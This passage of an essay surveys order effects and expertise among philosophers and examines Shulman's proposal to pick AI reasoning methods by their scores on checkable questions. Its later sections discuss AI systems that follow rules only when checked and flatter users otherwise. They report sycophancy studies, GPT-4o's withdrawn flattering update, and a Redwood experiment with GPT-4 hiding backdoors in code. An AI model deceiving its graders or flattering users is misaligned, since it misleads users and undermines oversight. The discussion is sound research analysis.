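Order affected ratings of Switch the most. Its average rating was 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. People who had just condemned Push or Drop apparently carried some of that disapproval over to Switch.

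Respondents got their order at random, so the gap between the two columns is a rough minimum for the share of people whose verdict depended on the order. Among the ethics professors the gap is 30 points. There were only 99 of them, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 48 points, and the difference between them and other philosophers may be chance. But nothing here suggests that specializing in ethics made people less affected by order. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem, or expertise on it, were no less affected either.

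Reflection did not help. Half the respondents were told to consider arguments on both sides and "different ways of describing the case", and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each case. They took about twice as long as the others but showed order and framing effects of about the same size. The study was large enough to detect even a small difference between philosophers and non-philosophers, and it found none that was clearly more than chance.

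The disease problem is the more troubling result for anyone who hopes that formal skill carries over. Whether to gamble with lives is an open question, but subtraction settles whether the two descriptions match (800 − 200 = 600). All these philosophers could do the subtraction, and 62% said they knew about framing effects, yet most failed to notice the equivalence, and the wording shifted their choices by 47 points.

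The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. If they do, it is rational to prefer the safe program under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect when the scenario came second, but those answers moved toward an even split. They grant that some other rational explanation may exist.

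Their earlier finding about principles held up less well. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the double-effect doctrine after one order and 62% after the other, a difference well within chance. The evidence that order affects philosophers' judgments is therefore strong for particular cases but mixed for the principles they build on them.

Other irrelevant factors affect philosophers. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that anyone defending philosophers' intuitions has to show that they are both different from other people's and better. In their experiment, the judgments of both philosophers and non-philosophers depended on whether a scenario described the respondent or somebody else as the agent. The effect was about the same size in both groups but ran in opposite directions, so philosophers' intuitions were different but not better. Personality matters as well. Extraverted people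 are more likely to judge that free will is compatible with determinism, and Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), found personality-related differences among people with verified expertise on free will.

### Reflection tests and philosophical views

Philosophers reason better than most people on some closed questions. Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found in 2010 that philosophers did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

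Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, asked whether people who do well on such tests hold different philosophical views. His two studies included 1,299 people, some with doctoral training in philosophy. In the second, 705 people answered 14 newer, mostly non-mathematical reflection questions and gave their views on 19 philosophical issues. The table gives some of the correlations between those views and the number of correct answers. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in people's views that is associated with the test score.

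| View | Correlation with reflection score | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Atheism rather than theism | 0.35 | 12% |
| The mind is physical | 0.29 | 8% |
| Science describes reality (scientific realism) | 0.23 | 5% |
| Divert the trolley | 0.19 | 4% |
| Moral realism | 0.08 | under 1% |
| Deontology rather than consequentialism | 0.00 | 0% |

Most of these links disappeared when Byrd controlled for philosophical training, numeracy, personality, open-mindedness, age and gender together. The remaining links concerned God, scientific realism and the meaning of names, and the one about names had gone in the opposite direction in his first study.

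The last row of the table bears most directly on contested ethics. With 705 people, the margin of error is about ±0.07, so a small sample can't explain the zero correlation. People who did well on reflection problems were more likely to divert the trolley, but no more likely to accept the general theory that is supposed to recommend diverting it. But a correlation with people's views can't show how well they defend them. Reflective people might argue more skillfully for both theories and still split between them in the same proportions as everyone else.

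Byrd suggests that the atheism result may arise because reflective people question whatever view is standard in their household or society. Other researchers have found that the link between reflection and disbelief varies across countries, which fits that explanation. If it is right, high scorers would tend to move away from the standard view whether or not it was true, so the result may not show where good reasoning leads.

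### What studying philosophy improves

Philosophers' good scores might only show that good reasoners choose philosophy. To test whether studying philosophy also improves reasoning, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used records of 649,511 American undergraduates, including 4,843 philosophy majors. They compared students' results near the end of college, adjusting for their scores from before college.

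Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal section of the SAT, a college admissions test, had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. After the adjustment, philosophy majors still averaged 573 on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, while other students averaged 540. On the LSAT, the law school admission test, which consists mostly of logic questions, they averaged 157 and other students 155. They ranked first among 57 majors on both measures, but 30th on the GRE's quantitative section. They also reported slightly better intellectual habits, such as curiosity and openness to other views, than classmates who had started out with similar habits.

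The adjustment is imperfect because the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so philosophy majors may have started with an advantage in logic that it didn't measure. The later scores also come only from students who took those tests. Still, a gain of about half a standard deviation in verbal reasoning is hard to dismiss.

But these students spent years on open questions and got better at tests with answer keys, which is the reverse of the effect at issue here. Prinzing and Vazquez did not measure whether the students' answers to open questions improved. The gains were also fairly narrow, since four years of reading and arguing helped with reading and arguing but had no detectable effect on mathematics.

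### Whether specialists agree more

If formal training helped people settle open questions, logicians might agree with each other more than other philosophers do. The figures below, from *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, cover philosophers in about 100 mostly PhD-granting departments, so they differ a little from those for the whole profession. The number of specialists who answered is in brackets.

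| Question and answer | All philosophers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: two boxes | 43% | Logicians 43% (58), decision theorists 73% (22) |
| Sleeping Beauty: one-third | 27% | Logicians 36% (28), decision theorists 54% (13) |
| Footbridge: don't push | 58% | Normative ethicists 70% (132) |
| Moral realism | 62% | Normative ethicists 74% (132), meta-ethicists 68% (94) |
| Personal identity depends on psychology | 44% | Decision theorists 67% (18), metaphysicians 39% (150) |

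Among logicians, 26% take one box in Newcomb's problem, compared with 28% of philosophers overall. Logicians lean slightly more toward one-third on Sleeping Beauty, but 28 people are too few to conclude much from, and 36% of them were undecided. Philosophers also disagree about logic itself, with 54% favoring classical logic and 26% favoring a non-classical alternative, as Bourget and Chalmers report.

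Agreement is greater among people who work on the particular question, although metaphysicians, who study personal identity, agree about it no more than others do. Greater agreement could mean that studying a question closely brings people nearer to the truth, or that students who already like the dominant view go into the field and learn to defend it. The survey can't separate these explanations because it records what specialists think now, not what they thought before specializing.

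Confidence doesn't help in choosing between them. Robert Nozick, quoted in the review *Newcomb's Problem*, found that almost everyone he asked thought it "perfectly clear and obvious what should be done", but they divided nearly evenly. If the problem has a right answer, about half of those confident people were wrong.

### Regularity and feedback

Daniel Kahneman is known for documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for studying people with excellent intuitions, such as experienced fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists worked out when each of them was right, and concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions.

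The environment has to be regular enough that visible cues reliably go with particular outcomes. Luck can play a large part, as it does in poker, where some hands and bets are still better than others. The expert also needs to have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman later illustrated this with two medical specialties. Anesthesiologists see the effects of their decisions within minutes. Radiologists often never learn whether a diagnosis was correct, so their intuitions have less opportunity to improve.

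The Monty Hall problem meets both conditions. Anyone can play a hundred rounds with playing cards and see that switching wins about two-thirds of them. The environment may also be regular for the Repugnant Conclusion, because if there are moral truths, similar cases probably have similar answers. But nobody has ever found out that their verdict about a population of barely happy people was mistaken the way a poker player does. Practice without such feedback can make people faster and more confident but no more accurate.

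In *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* (2010), Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues challenge the claim that philosophers can rely on their intuitions because they are experts, like chess masters. They argue that this kind of expertise comes from training with reliable feedback, which philosophy does not obviously supply. A chess player who misjudges a position tends to lose the game, but a philosopher who misjudges a thought experiment may hear an objection from someone with no better access to the right answer. *(Philosophical) Disagreements are not Rational*, an online post, calls this strategy indirect because it compares philosophy with other fields instead of testing philosophers. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found are direct evidence, and they are consistent with the argument.

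Intelligence analysts also get poor feedback, often never learning whether an assessment was right. A 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues similarly found that analysts were more prone to framing effects in the disease problem than college students were. However, a broader review of framing studies found no consistent difference between groups of participants.

### Replies in defense of philosophers

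Timothy Williamson has argued that the burden of proof lies with the critics. Nobody thinks that scientists' training in running experiments contaminates their results, and he sees no reason to assume that philosophers' training in thought experiments is worthless until someone shows otherwise. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* considers this fair but suggests that it may protect the defenders only temporarily, because researchers can easily test philosophers on the factors already known to sway laypeople. Researchers have since done so, and other studies have confirmed the order effects. The largest study of ethicists, by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, tested for five known biases. Ethicists showed some of them, and in some cases had a slight advantage over laypeople, though a much smaller one than people would expect a chess master to have over a novice.

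Regina Rini objects to the choice of cases. Trolley problems are new to most laypeople but very familiar to philosophers, so the two groups are not doing the same task. A philosopher may be recalling what they once concluded or what the literature says instead of judging the case afresh. This is a good reason to use unfamiliar cases in future tests, but the objection is weaker against the existing results. Someone recalling a settled conclusion should be less affected by the order of the questions, yet even philosophers who reported a stable view were affected.

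A stronger reply is that philosophers write papers over months, and colleagues and referees check them for inconsistencies. The survey collected quick verdicts, and even in the reflection group the median respondent spent less than two minutes on a case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves say they would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the most important work on the trolley problem, to change her verdict with the order of presentation. Slow, shared work does provide one kind of feedback, because critics can show that a set of views is inconsistent, as the mere addition proof does, but it helps much less in deciding which of the inconsistent claims to drop.

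Defenders can also argue that philosophers' expertise lies in evaluating arguments rather than in reaching verdicts. Deanna Kuhn found in 1991 that philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups, including schoolteachers. That fits with Cooper and colleagues' finding that raters can agree about an argument's strength while disagreeing about its conclusion. If philosophical training improves how people evaluate arguments but not how they choose premises, that would explain why philosophers do well on the LSAT but still disagree about the footbridge case.

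### Transfer and trespassing

Psychologists have studied transfer, or how far learning on one task carries over to another, for more than a century. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), argued that researchers kept disagreeing partly because they meant different things by "far" transfer. They proposed measuring distance by several dimensions, including the subject, the place, the time since learning, the purpose, whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task. Taking a probability exam a week after learning the material in the same classroom is near transfer, while using probability ten years later to judge an argument about future generations is far transfer on most of these dimensions.

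Far transfer is hard to find. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess, music and working-memory training in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017). The apparent benefits for general thinking or school results were smaller in better-designed studies, and close to zero when the comparison group also did an engaging activity. Chess players score higher on intelligence tests, but the training studies suggest that this is mostly because able people take up chess.

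Training in logic can fail to improve performance even on other logic problems. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, with a letter on one side of each card and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, but most people choose A and 4 or just A. Patricia Cheng and colleagues found in 1986 that a 40-hour university course in formal logic did not make undergraduates better at this task, even though it covered the rule of inference needed to choose the 7. A short lesson on how obligations work did help, perhaps because "if you do this, you must do that" is closer to how people already reason.

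Transfer does happen when training resembles its later use. Darrin Lehman and colleagues reported in 1988 that graduate students in psychology and medicine became much better at statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while chemistry students did not. Psychology and medicine require more reasoning about messy, uncertain cases than chemistry does. The nearest equivalent for open questions would be practice in weighing conflicting considerations, which no course in proofs provides.

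Nathan Ballantyne's 2019 paper "Epistemic Trespassing" describes experts who ignore this problem and pass judgement on questions in another field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C despite the objections of most medical researchers. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. They might reply that their own skills carry over, but they need some reason to think so, and the studies of transfer suggest doubting this by default. Trespassing is also hard to notice in oneself, since a person needs some competence in a field to see what they are missing.

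A logician with firm views about population ethics would be trespassing in this sense if their only expertise were in proofs. The harder cases are questions that belong to several fields. Deciding how much to spend on people who will live in 200 years takes economics, climate science and ethics, so nobody has all the expertise needed. Ballantyne advises people to become much less confident about such questions.

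### From philosophers to language models

These findings apply only partly to AI systems, because the systems learn differently. A language model trains on nearly all written subjects at once, which shortens some of the distances that Barnett and Ceci describe between learning a skill and using it. Its training and use both take the form of text, and it doesn't lose what it learned over time. It might therefore transfer skills that a person would use only in the classroom. But the differences in subject and purpose remain, and models have also failed to transfer skills between similar subjects. In the training study that compared several subjects, practice in mathematics hardly improved accuracy on logic puzzles.

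Trespassing is also different for a model, which has no home field. A model has read the medical literature as well as the chemistry, so it is less likely than Pauling to be missing the evidence. It may still lack the skill to weigh that evidence, and its fluency makes this harder to notice. A chemist writing about ethics often misuses a term or overlooks a standard objection, whereas a model rarely does, even when its judgement is no better than the chemist's.

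Researchers can average out most of an order effect in a model by questioning fresh copies in every order, which they can't do with a philosopher. They have no such remedy for missing feedback, the respect in which models and philosophers are most alike. On closed questions, verifiable-reward training meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise better than any human education does, because the model makes millions of attempts and gets an immediate, unambiguous result each time. On population ethics, developers can supply at most a person's rating or another model's prediction of one. Ratings are also a regular environment with quick feedback, so a model can become an expert on what the raters approve of, including mistakes.

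## Choosing reasoning methods by their checkable results

People can check whether an AI system's proofs and forecasts are right, but not whether its views on population ethics are. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes testing ways of reasoning on subjects with checkable answers, then using the best of them on questions that nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog, whose guest post also describes the escalating ladder, calls this arguably the most promising plan for getting AI to reason about philosophy.

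### The proposal

An epistemic constitution is a set of rules for forming beliefs. Two people with the same evidence can reach different conclusions because one prefers the simplest theory that roughly fits and the other prefers the theory that fits best. A constitution settles such choices in advance. In the guest post, the plan has four steps:

1. Developers train several very capable AI systems, each under a different constitution. The constitutions differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they favor intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, how they rank the virtues of a theory, how they trade simplicity against fit with the data, and how they extend lessons from observation to questions that observation can't reach.
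2. Developers score the systems on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
3. They keep the constitution that scores best, or a mix of the best ones.
4. They ask the systems that follow it open questions, and trust the answers.

Shulman's own version, from an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, compares rules of reasoning more than whole systems. People would write the rules in ordinary language, and an AI system would check whether an answer follows them. Researchers would then measure how each rule affects accuracy on questions with knowable answers. One rule is to ask whether you would accept the same argument if the political sides were swapped. Another is to state a hypothesis before looking at the data.

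Shulman points to scientific publishing as evidence that a rule of this kind can make a large difference. Only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone has seen the results. Shulman says these studies hold up about as often as they should.

He also wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible. A long enough set could contain the answer to every test question, so a perfect score would not be evidence that it would do well on new ones.

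Algebra is not much like philosophy, so Shulman suggests a harder test. Researchers could give a system only the information available in 1900 and ask it to anticipate quantum mechanics or modern AI. People in 1900 had no decisive evidence on such questions, but the answers are known now. But there has been only one history. Rewarding a system for correct predictions about quantum mechanics also gives it information about whether nuclear weapons exist, so the question about nuclear weapons is no longer an independent test. Predictions about millions of people's lives would provide many independent tests, but they are less like philosophy.

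Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), which thanks Shulman for many of its ideas, also recommends finding strategies that work where the answers are known and applying them where they are not. One possible strategy is to train AI systems to spot arguments that people find equally persuasive whether the conclusion is true or false. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* proposes using forecasts of one to twelve months as a "lab" to learn which kinds of argument work, then applying the lessons to forecasts too distant to check. It adds that the lessons should be interpretable to people, so that they generalize sensibly.

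### What a good record can certify

Alvin Goldman considered a similar problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. She can look at their arguments, what other experts think, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman argues that she can use track records even when she can't judge the experts' claims herself, because some claims are hard to make but easy to check later. For example, she can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicted it would, even if she can't calculate the date. A record of correct eclipse predictions lets her rely on an astronomer whose methods she doesn't understand.

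An astronomer's record of predicting eclipses is a reason to trust the astronomer about the next one. Shulman's plan would go further by counting a method's record in astronomy and other checkable subjects as a reason to trust that method in ethics.

Robert Cummins, in "Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium" (1998), compares intuitions to a scientific instrument, which scientists have to calibrate on things they already know about by other means. People could check an early telescope by pointing it at a distant ship and then waiting for the ship to reach the harbor. Philosophers can't calibrate moral intuitions unless they have some independent way of telling which moral claims are true, and if they had one, they would no longer need the intuitions.

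A defender of Shulman's plan could reply that the telescope is a good precedent. Nobody in the seventeenth century could visit the moon to check what Galileo saw there. People could test his telescope only on objects on Earth, and the results carried over to the moon because light from the moon passes through a lens in the same way as light from a ship. So testing an instrument on nearby things can justify trusting it on distant ones, as long as it works the same way in both cases. Shulman's plan therefore requires that whatever makes a method accurate about eclipses and proofs also makes it accurate about ethics.

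Michael Cholbi doubts that ordinary people could confirm this by judging the ethical answers themselves. In "Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem" (2007), he argues that people who need moral advice can't tell whether it is correct, and that people who can tell don't need it. Anyone who tried to check the winning system's answer about the Repugnant Conclusion would be in the first group.

### Whether philosophy needs its own method

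Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has discussed with Forethought whether AI systems' philosophical competence will lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. He argues that people understand how mathematics and science work much better than how philosophy works. Mathematics has a formal account in axiomatic set theory, which states the assumptions from which nearly all of mathematics follows, and science has one in Solomonoff induction, an idealized procedure for learning from observations. Dai thinks that these accounts are incomplete but that philosophy has nothing comparable.

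In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he also points out that philosophers keep changing their minds as new arguments appear and never know when they have reached a correct answer. He has told Shulman he finds it suspicious that the same AI-based methods would happen to work equally well for science and philosophy.

Solomonoff induction shows why a reasoning method might work on questions with checkable answers but not on open ones. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that predicts observations, and gives a program of length L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L). A 10-bit program therefore starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit program (1/1,024 versus 1/8,192). The procedure then discards every program that makes a wrong prediction, so if the shorter program is wrong, the evidence will eventually eliminate it despite its head start.

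Now suppose that the total view in population ethics takes 10 bits to state, and that the critical-level view takes 13 because it also has to specify a cutoff. The total view again starts eight times as likely. But neither theory predicts any observation, so no data can eliminate either one or change the ratio. A preference for simplicity does well in science partly because data can correct it. A high score on scientific questions is therefore evidence for the preference combined with that correction, which is missing in ethics.

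Timothy Williamson takes the opposite view and regards philosophy as one science among others. He thinks it advances as most sciences do, through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, and that theoretical physics might even be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He argues mostly by rejecting proposed differences between philosophy and science, each of which he considers either trivial or a misdescription of one or the other. It is not clear that he has answered one difference, the lack of a formal account.

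Even if Williamson is right that philosophy is a science, that isn't enough to support Shulman's plan, because the sciences differ greatly. "Run a randomized trial" is excellent advice in medicine but useless in pure mathematics. A rule that works well in several sciences might therefore fail in another.

Researchers could test this by ranking the constitutions by their scores in mathematics, physics and forecasting, then checking whether the ranking predicts scores in a subject they left out, such as economics. They could repeat this with each subject left out in turn. If the ranking held up every time, that would be some evidence for a general method of reasoning. If it changed from subject to subject, there would be little reason to expect it to hold in ethics. The training studies give mixed evidence on whether it would hold, since practice in mathematics improved programming but hardly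 helped with logic puzzles.

Forethought groups philosophy with forecasting and geopolitical strategy as ways of understanding the world, which it contrasts with building new technologies. Work on technology usually gets better feedback, allows more precise mathematical models, divides more easily into separate parts and is less political. If this is right, a method's record in forecasting is a better guide to how well it will work in philosophy than its record in programming.

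Philosophers already use some tools from subjects where results can be checked. One is the Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. It comes from gambling, where people can count what they lose. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. They should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they pay $1.20 and are certain to get back $1. Philosophers use this to argue that a rational person's degrees of confidence must obey the laws of probability. But the argument only shows that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, which a perfect prover could also show. It doesn't help us choose between consistent sets.

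### Three constitutions with the same score

Suppose developers test three constitutions on 1,000 checkable questions, and a system following each of them gets 980 right. The constitutions are identical except for a weight, w, which determines how much a theory's fit with intuitions about cases counts. The rest of the weight, 1 − w, goes to the simplicity and plausibility of the theory's general principles. Each system rates a theory by the formula:

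score = w × fit with cases + (1 − w) × strength of principles

The ratings below are invented, but they reflect common opinions about the three theories. The total view has simple principles but implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which clashes with most people's intuitions. The critical-level view avoids that conclusion but relies on a cutoff that looks arbitrary.

| Theory | Repugnant Conclusion | Fit with cases | Strength of principles |
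|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Accepts it | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Critical-level view | Rejects it | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Average view | Rejects it | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The three systems agree about all of these ratings, and yet they choose different theories:

| Weight on cases (w) | Total view | Critical-level view | Average view | Verdict on the Repugnant Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.42 | True |
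| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | False |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.48 | False |

The verdict changes when w passes about 0.43. The 1,000 questions cannot show which side of that threshold is correct, because the validity of a proof or the timing of an eclipse does not depend on anyone's intuitions about cases. A million more questions of the same type would not help, because changing w would not affect accuracy on them.

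Some checkable questions do test intuitions. In the Monty Hall problem, most people's first reaction is wrong, as a calculation shows, so a system that put a lot of weight on first reactions would lose points. If the test contained many such questions, the constitution with the smallest w would win, and a system following it would conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. But the lost points would show that intuitions about probability are unreliable, and moral intuitions might be better or worse. Under a fourth constitution, a system could distrust intuitions about probability but trust intuitions about ethics, and it would earn the same score as a system that distrusted both.

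Shulman's preference for simple sets of rules favors treating both subjects alike. That is a reasonable default but not a finding. People often have good judgement in one area and bad judgement in another. For example, someone who is bad at estimating distances may be very good at remembering faces.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reasoning alone may not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions, but suggests that very capable AI systems might start with better ones. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and an AI system might not have that bias. If people reject the Repugnant Conclusion only because they can't grasp how many lives it involves, the total view deserves a higher rating for its fit with cases. With w at 0.5, raising that rating from 0.3 to anything above 0.4 would reverse the verdict. Psychologists can check whether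 people react differently to a million lives and a billion, but not how someone who grasped the difference ought to react.

The post also suggests mixing the views of the best constitutions, so that the quirks of any one do less damage. In the example, a vote among the three systems would reject the Repugnant Conclusion by two to one. If the developers had chosen weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the vote would have accepted it by the same margin, so the result depends on which constitutions they happened to include.

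The three systems do all rank the average view below the critical-level view. Every possible weight gives this result because the average view has lower ratings in both columns. A plan like Shulman's could therefore rule out some theories without settling how much intuitions should count. Bentham's Bulldog lists the falsity of average utilitarianism among the things philosophers plausibly already know.

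### Following the method where nobody can check

Even if the plan finds a good constitution, the system has to follow it on open questions as faithfully as it did during the test. That depends on its disposition as well as its capability, and Carlsmith worries more about disposition. A superintelligent system would know how people would extend their ethics to a new case, but that knowledge would not make it act accordingly.

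Carlsmith tentatively suggests why disposition might be harder to secure in philosophy than elsewhere. There may be an objectively good way to reason about whether a new technology is safe, one that different species would all arrive at, and training on many other tasks could instill it by default. If the way people do ethics is partly peculiar to humans, training on other tasks is less likely to instill that way of doing ethics.

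A system's record on checkable questions is weak evidence that it is disposed to follow the rules, because it could be following them there only to score well. A system that followed its constitution whenever its answers could be checked, and otherwise told users what they wanted to hear, would have the same record as one that always followed it.

Language models have shown a similar tendency. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) showed models a short biography in which a user revealed their views, followed by a question on which people disagree, sometimes taken from the PhilPapers survey. On the philosophy questions, the largest models gave the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. Those models are now very old, but the incentive to flatter remains. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language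 Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its pre-release tests had generally looked good.

Researchers can detect flattery of individual users without an answer key by asking a system the same question as a user who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and as one who rejects it, then checking whether the answer changes. Shulman's rule about swapping political sides works the same way. But a system that gave everyone the answer its graders had liked would pass this test, because its answer would not depend on the user.

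Shulman describes a more demanding test, in which developers would train a system to deceive people while obeying all the rules of good reasoning, and would strengthen the rules until the deception failed every time. He mentions an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in computer programs while researchers tested procedures for catching them. The procedures worked only partly, but the researchers could tell when one had failed because a program either has a backdoor or doesn't. Nobody could establish in the same way that a system's deceptive argument for the Repugnant Conclusion had worked.

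Examining how a system reasons may be more promising, because this is possible for open questions too. Carlsmith recommends tools that make a system's reasoning visible, and experiments that let systems reflect on their own ethical views in a contained setting to see what they conclude. Forethought proposes verifying that systems told to use a particular strategy actually use it. In the example of the three constitutions, this would mean confirming that a system whose rules set w at 0.5 gave cases half the weight. That would show whether the system followed the rule, but not whether the rule was a good one.

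Cholbi argues that disposition matters for human moral experts as well, because they have to be motivated by their own moral judgements, not just give correct advice. A chemist, by contrast, can be an expert on poisons without caring whether anyone gets poisoned. If Cholbi is right, an AI system could answer every ethical question correctly and still not be a moral expert.

### Testing the rules on ethics itself

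If the problem is that the checkable questions come from the wrong subjects, developers could add some from ethics. One commenter at Forethought proposed using cases where people are already confident of the answer. Another replied that this seems to avoid the question of what method to use for labeling answers as right.

Some of these cases might come from history. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Shulman which moral controversy AI might resolve, he discussed past ones, such as the divine right of kings and the exclusion of women from professions, because any current example would offend somebody. Developers could give a system only texts written before 1700, ask it whether God had granted kings their authority, and give points to constitutions that led it to the modern answer.

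This would be a better test than algebra, but it has two weaknesses. First, the answer key is current opinion. A constitution that led an AI to guess where opinion was heading would score as well as one that led it to the truth, and Carlsmith warns that a consensus in ethics feels much less like "ground truth" than a resolved forecast does. Second, people tend to be most confident where intuitions about cases agree with general principles. Nearly everyone thinks that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and a constitution would lead to that answer whatever its value of w.

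Cases where intuitions and principles conflict would distinguish the constitutions, but the right answers to those cases are contested. Philosophers are divided, for example, about whether to push the man off the footbridge. If developers marked "don't push" as correct, constitutions with a high w would score better, and the winner would probably reject the Repugnant Conclusion. If they marked "push" as correct, the winner would probably accept it. The test result would therefore reflect a premise the developers chose when they wrote the answer key.

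Shulman's historical examples suggest that the plan could do the most good where people rely on false factual claims, as defenders of the old order often did. Some argued that women should be barred from a profession because they did not want to enter it, which Shulman calls absurd, since a ban would then have no purpose. A method with an excellent record on factual questions would expose such claims, and he expects it would discredit parts of every political, philosophical and religious system. It would help much less with the Repugnant Conclusion, because people who disagree about it disagree about few facts.

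One reader at Forethought argues that people can also judge whether the rules are plausible in themselves. They can then adjust for known differences between checkable and uncheckable subjects, rather than simply extrapolate from scores. Shulman wants the rules to be few and in plain language, so people could read them. Most would accept a rule such as "hold evidence to the same standard whichever side it favors" without seeing any test results.

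They would not agree as easily on the value of w. Peter Singer has argued that reactions to cases like the footbridge come from emotions that evolved in small groups and deserve little weight. Other philosophers think a theory is refuted if it conflicts with enough firm judgements about cases. So judging the rules directly turns a dispute about populations into a dispute about method. That could still be progress, because the same rule applies to many questions. Someone who wanted a high w to reject the Repugnant Conclusion would have to accept what a high w implies about every other moral question.

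Forethought suggests that people may find it easier to agree on an AI-based method before they know which side it will favor. This works when nobody can predict the method's answer. But philosophers can often work out in advance what a given weight w implies about the Repugnant Conclusion, and some would choose the weight to get the answer they want.

### When agreement between systems is evidence

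Shulman expects that if people of every political party, country and religion train AI systems for accuracy, the systems will give the same answers about what is true in the world. He compares this to how scientists from religions with incompatible creation stories agree about roughly when the dinosaurs lived. Their agreement gives an outsider a reason to believe them. Forethought suggests that groups with different politics could each train their own truth-seeking AI and notice that the systems tend to converge. Bentham's Bulldog would extend this to philosophy and trust the answers on which very different approaches agree.

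The scientists' agreement is impressive because they began with conflicting beliefs and evidence from the rocks changed their minds. Goldman's general condition is that another expert's agreement adds weight to a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. For example, a disciple who repeats whatever a guru says adds no weight to the guru's claims.

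Suppose five AI systems all answer yes to a question that had an even chance of either answer, and each system is right 60% of the time. Let c be the chance that all five got their answer from a single shared source, in which case they are right or wrong together. Otherwise they judge independently. Then the chance that all five say yes is

- c × 0.6 + (1 − c) × 0.6⁵ if the true answer is yes
- c × 0.4 + (1 − c) × 0.4⁵ if the true answer is no

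The first figure divided by the sum of the two gives the probability that yes is correct.

| Chance of a shared source (c) | Probability that the unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 60% |

Even a 10% chance of a shared source removes more than half of what the agreement had added. Adding more agreeing systems eventually lowers the probability that their shared answer is right. With the same 10% chance and 20 systems in agreement, that probability falls back to about 60%. Independent systems that are each right only 60% of the time would almost never all agree, so agreement among 20 of them suggests a shared source.

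Language models with different constitutions still have sources in common, including much of their training text and perhaps the tastes of the people who rate their answers. The three systems in the example all ranked the average view below the critical-level view because they used the same ratings. If those ratings came from the same few hundred papers on population ethics, the agreement would mostly reflect what the papers' authors thought.

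Developers could make agreement more informative by starting the systems further apart. They could train one on text by defenders of the total view and another on text by its critics, then let both read everything and argue with each other. If the two ended up with the same view, their agreement would be more like that of the scientists who gave up their creation stories. It would still be weaker evidence, because the systems would have changed their views in response to arguments rather than physical evidence such as rocks, and an argument can persuade both sides without being sound.

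Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two systems with equally good records on checkable questions give opposite answers about the Repugnant Conclusion, and the question has a right answer, then one of them is wrong. Developers would know this without an answer key, and would also know that the checkable questions had not been enough to choose between the two methods.
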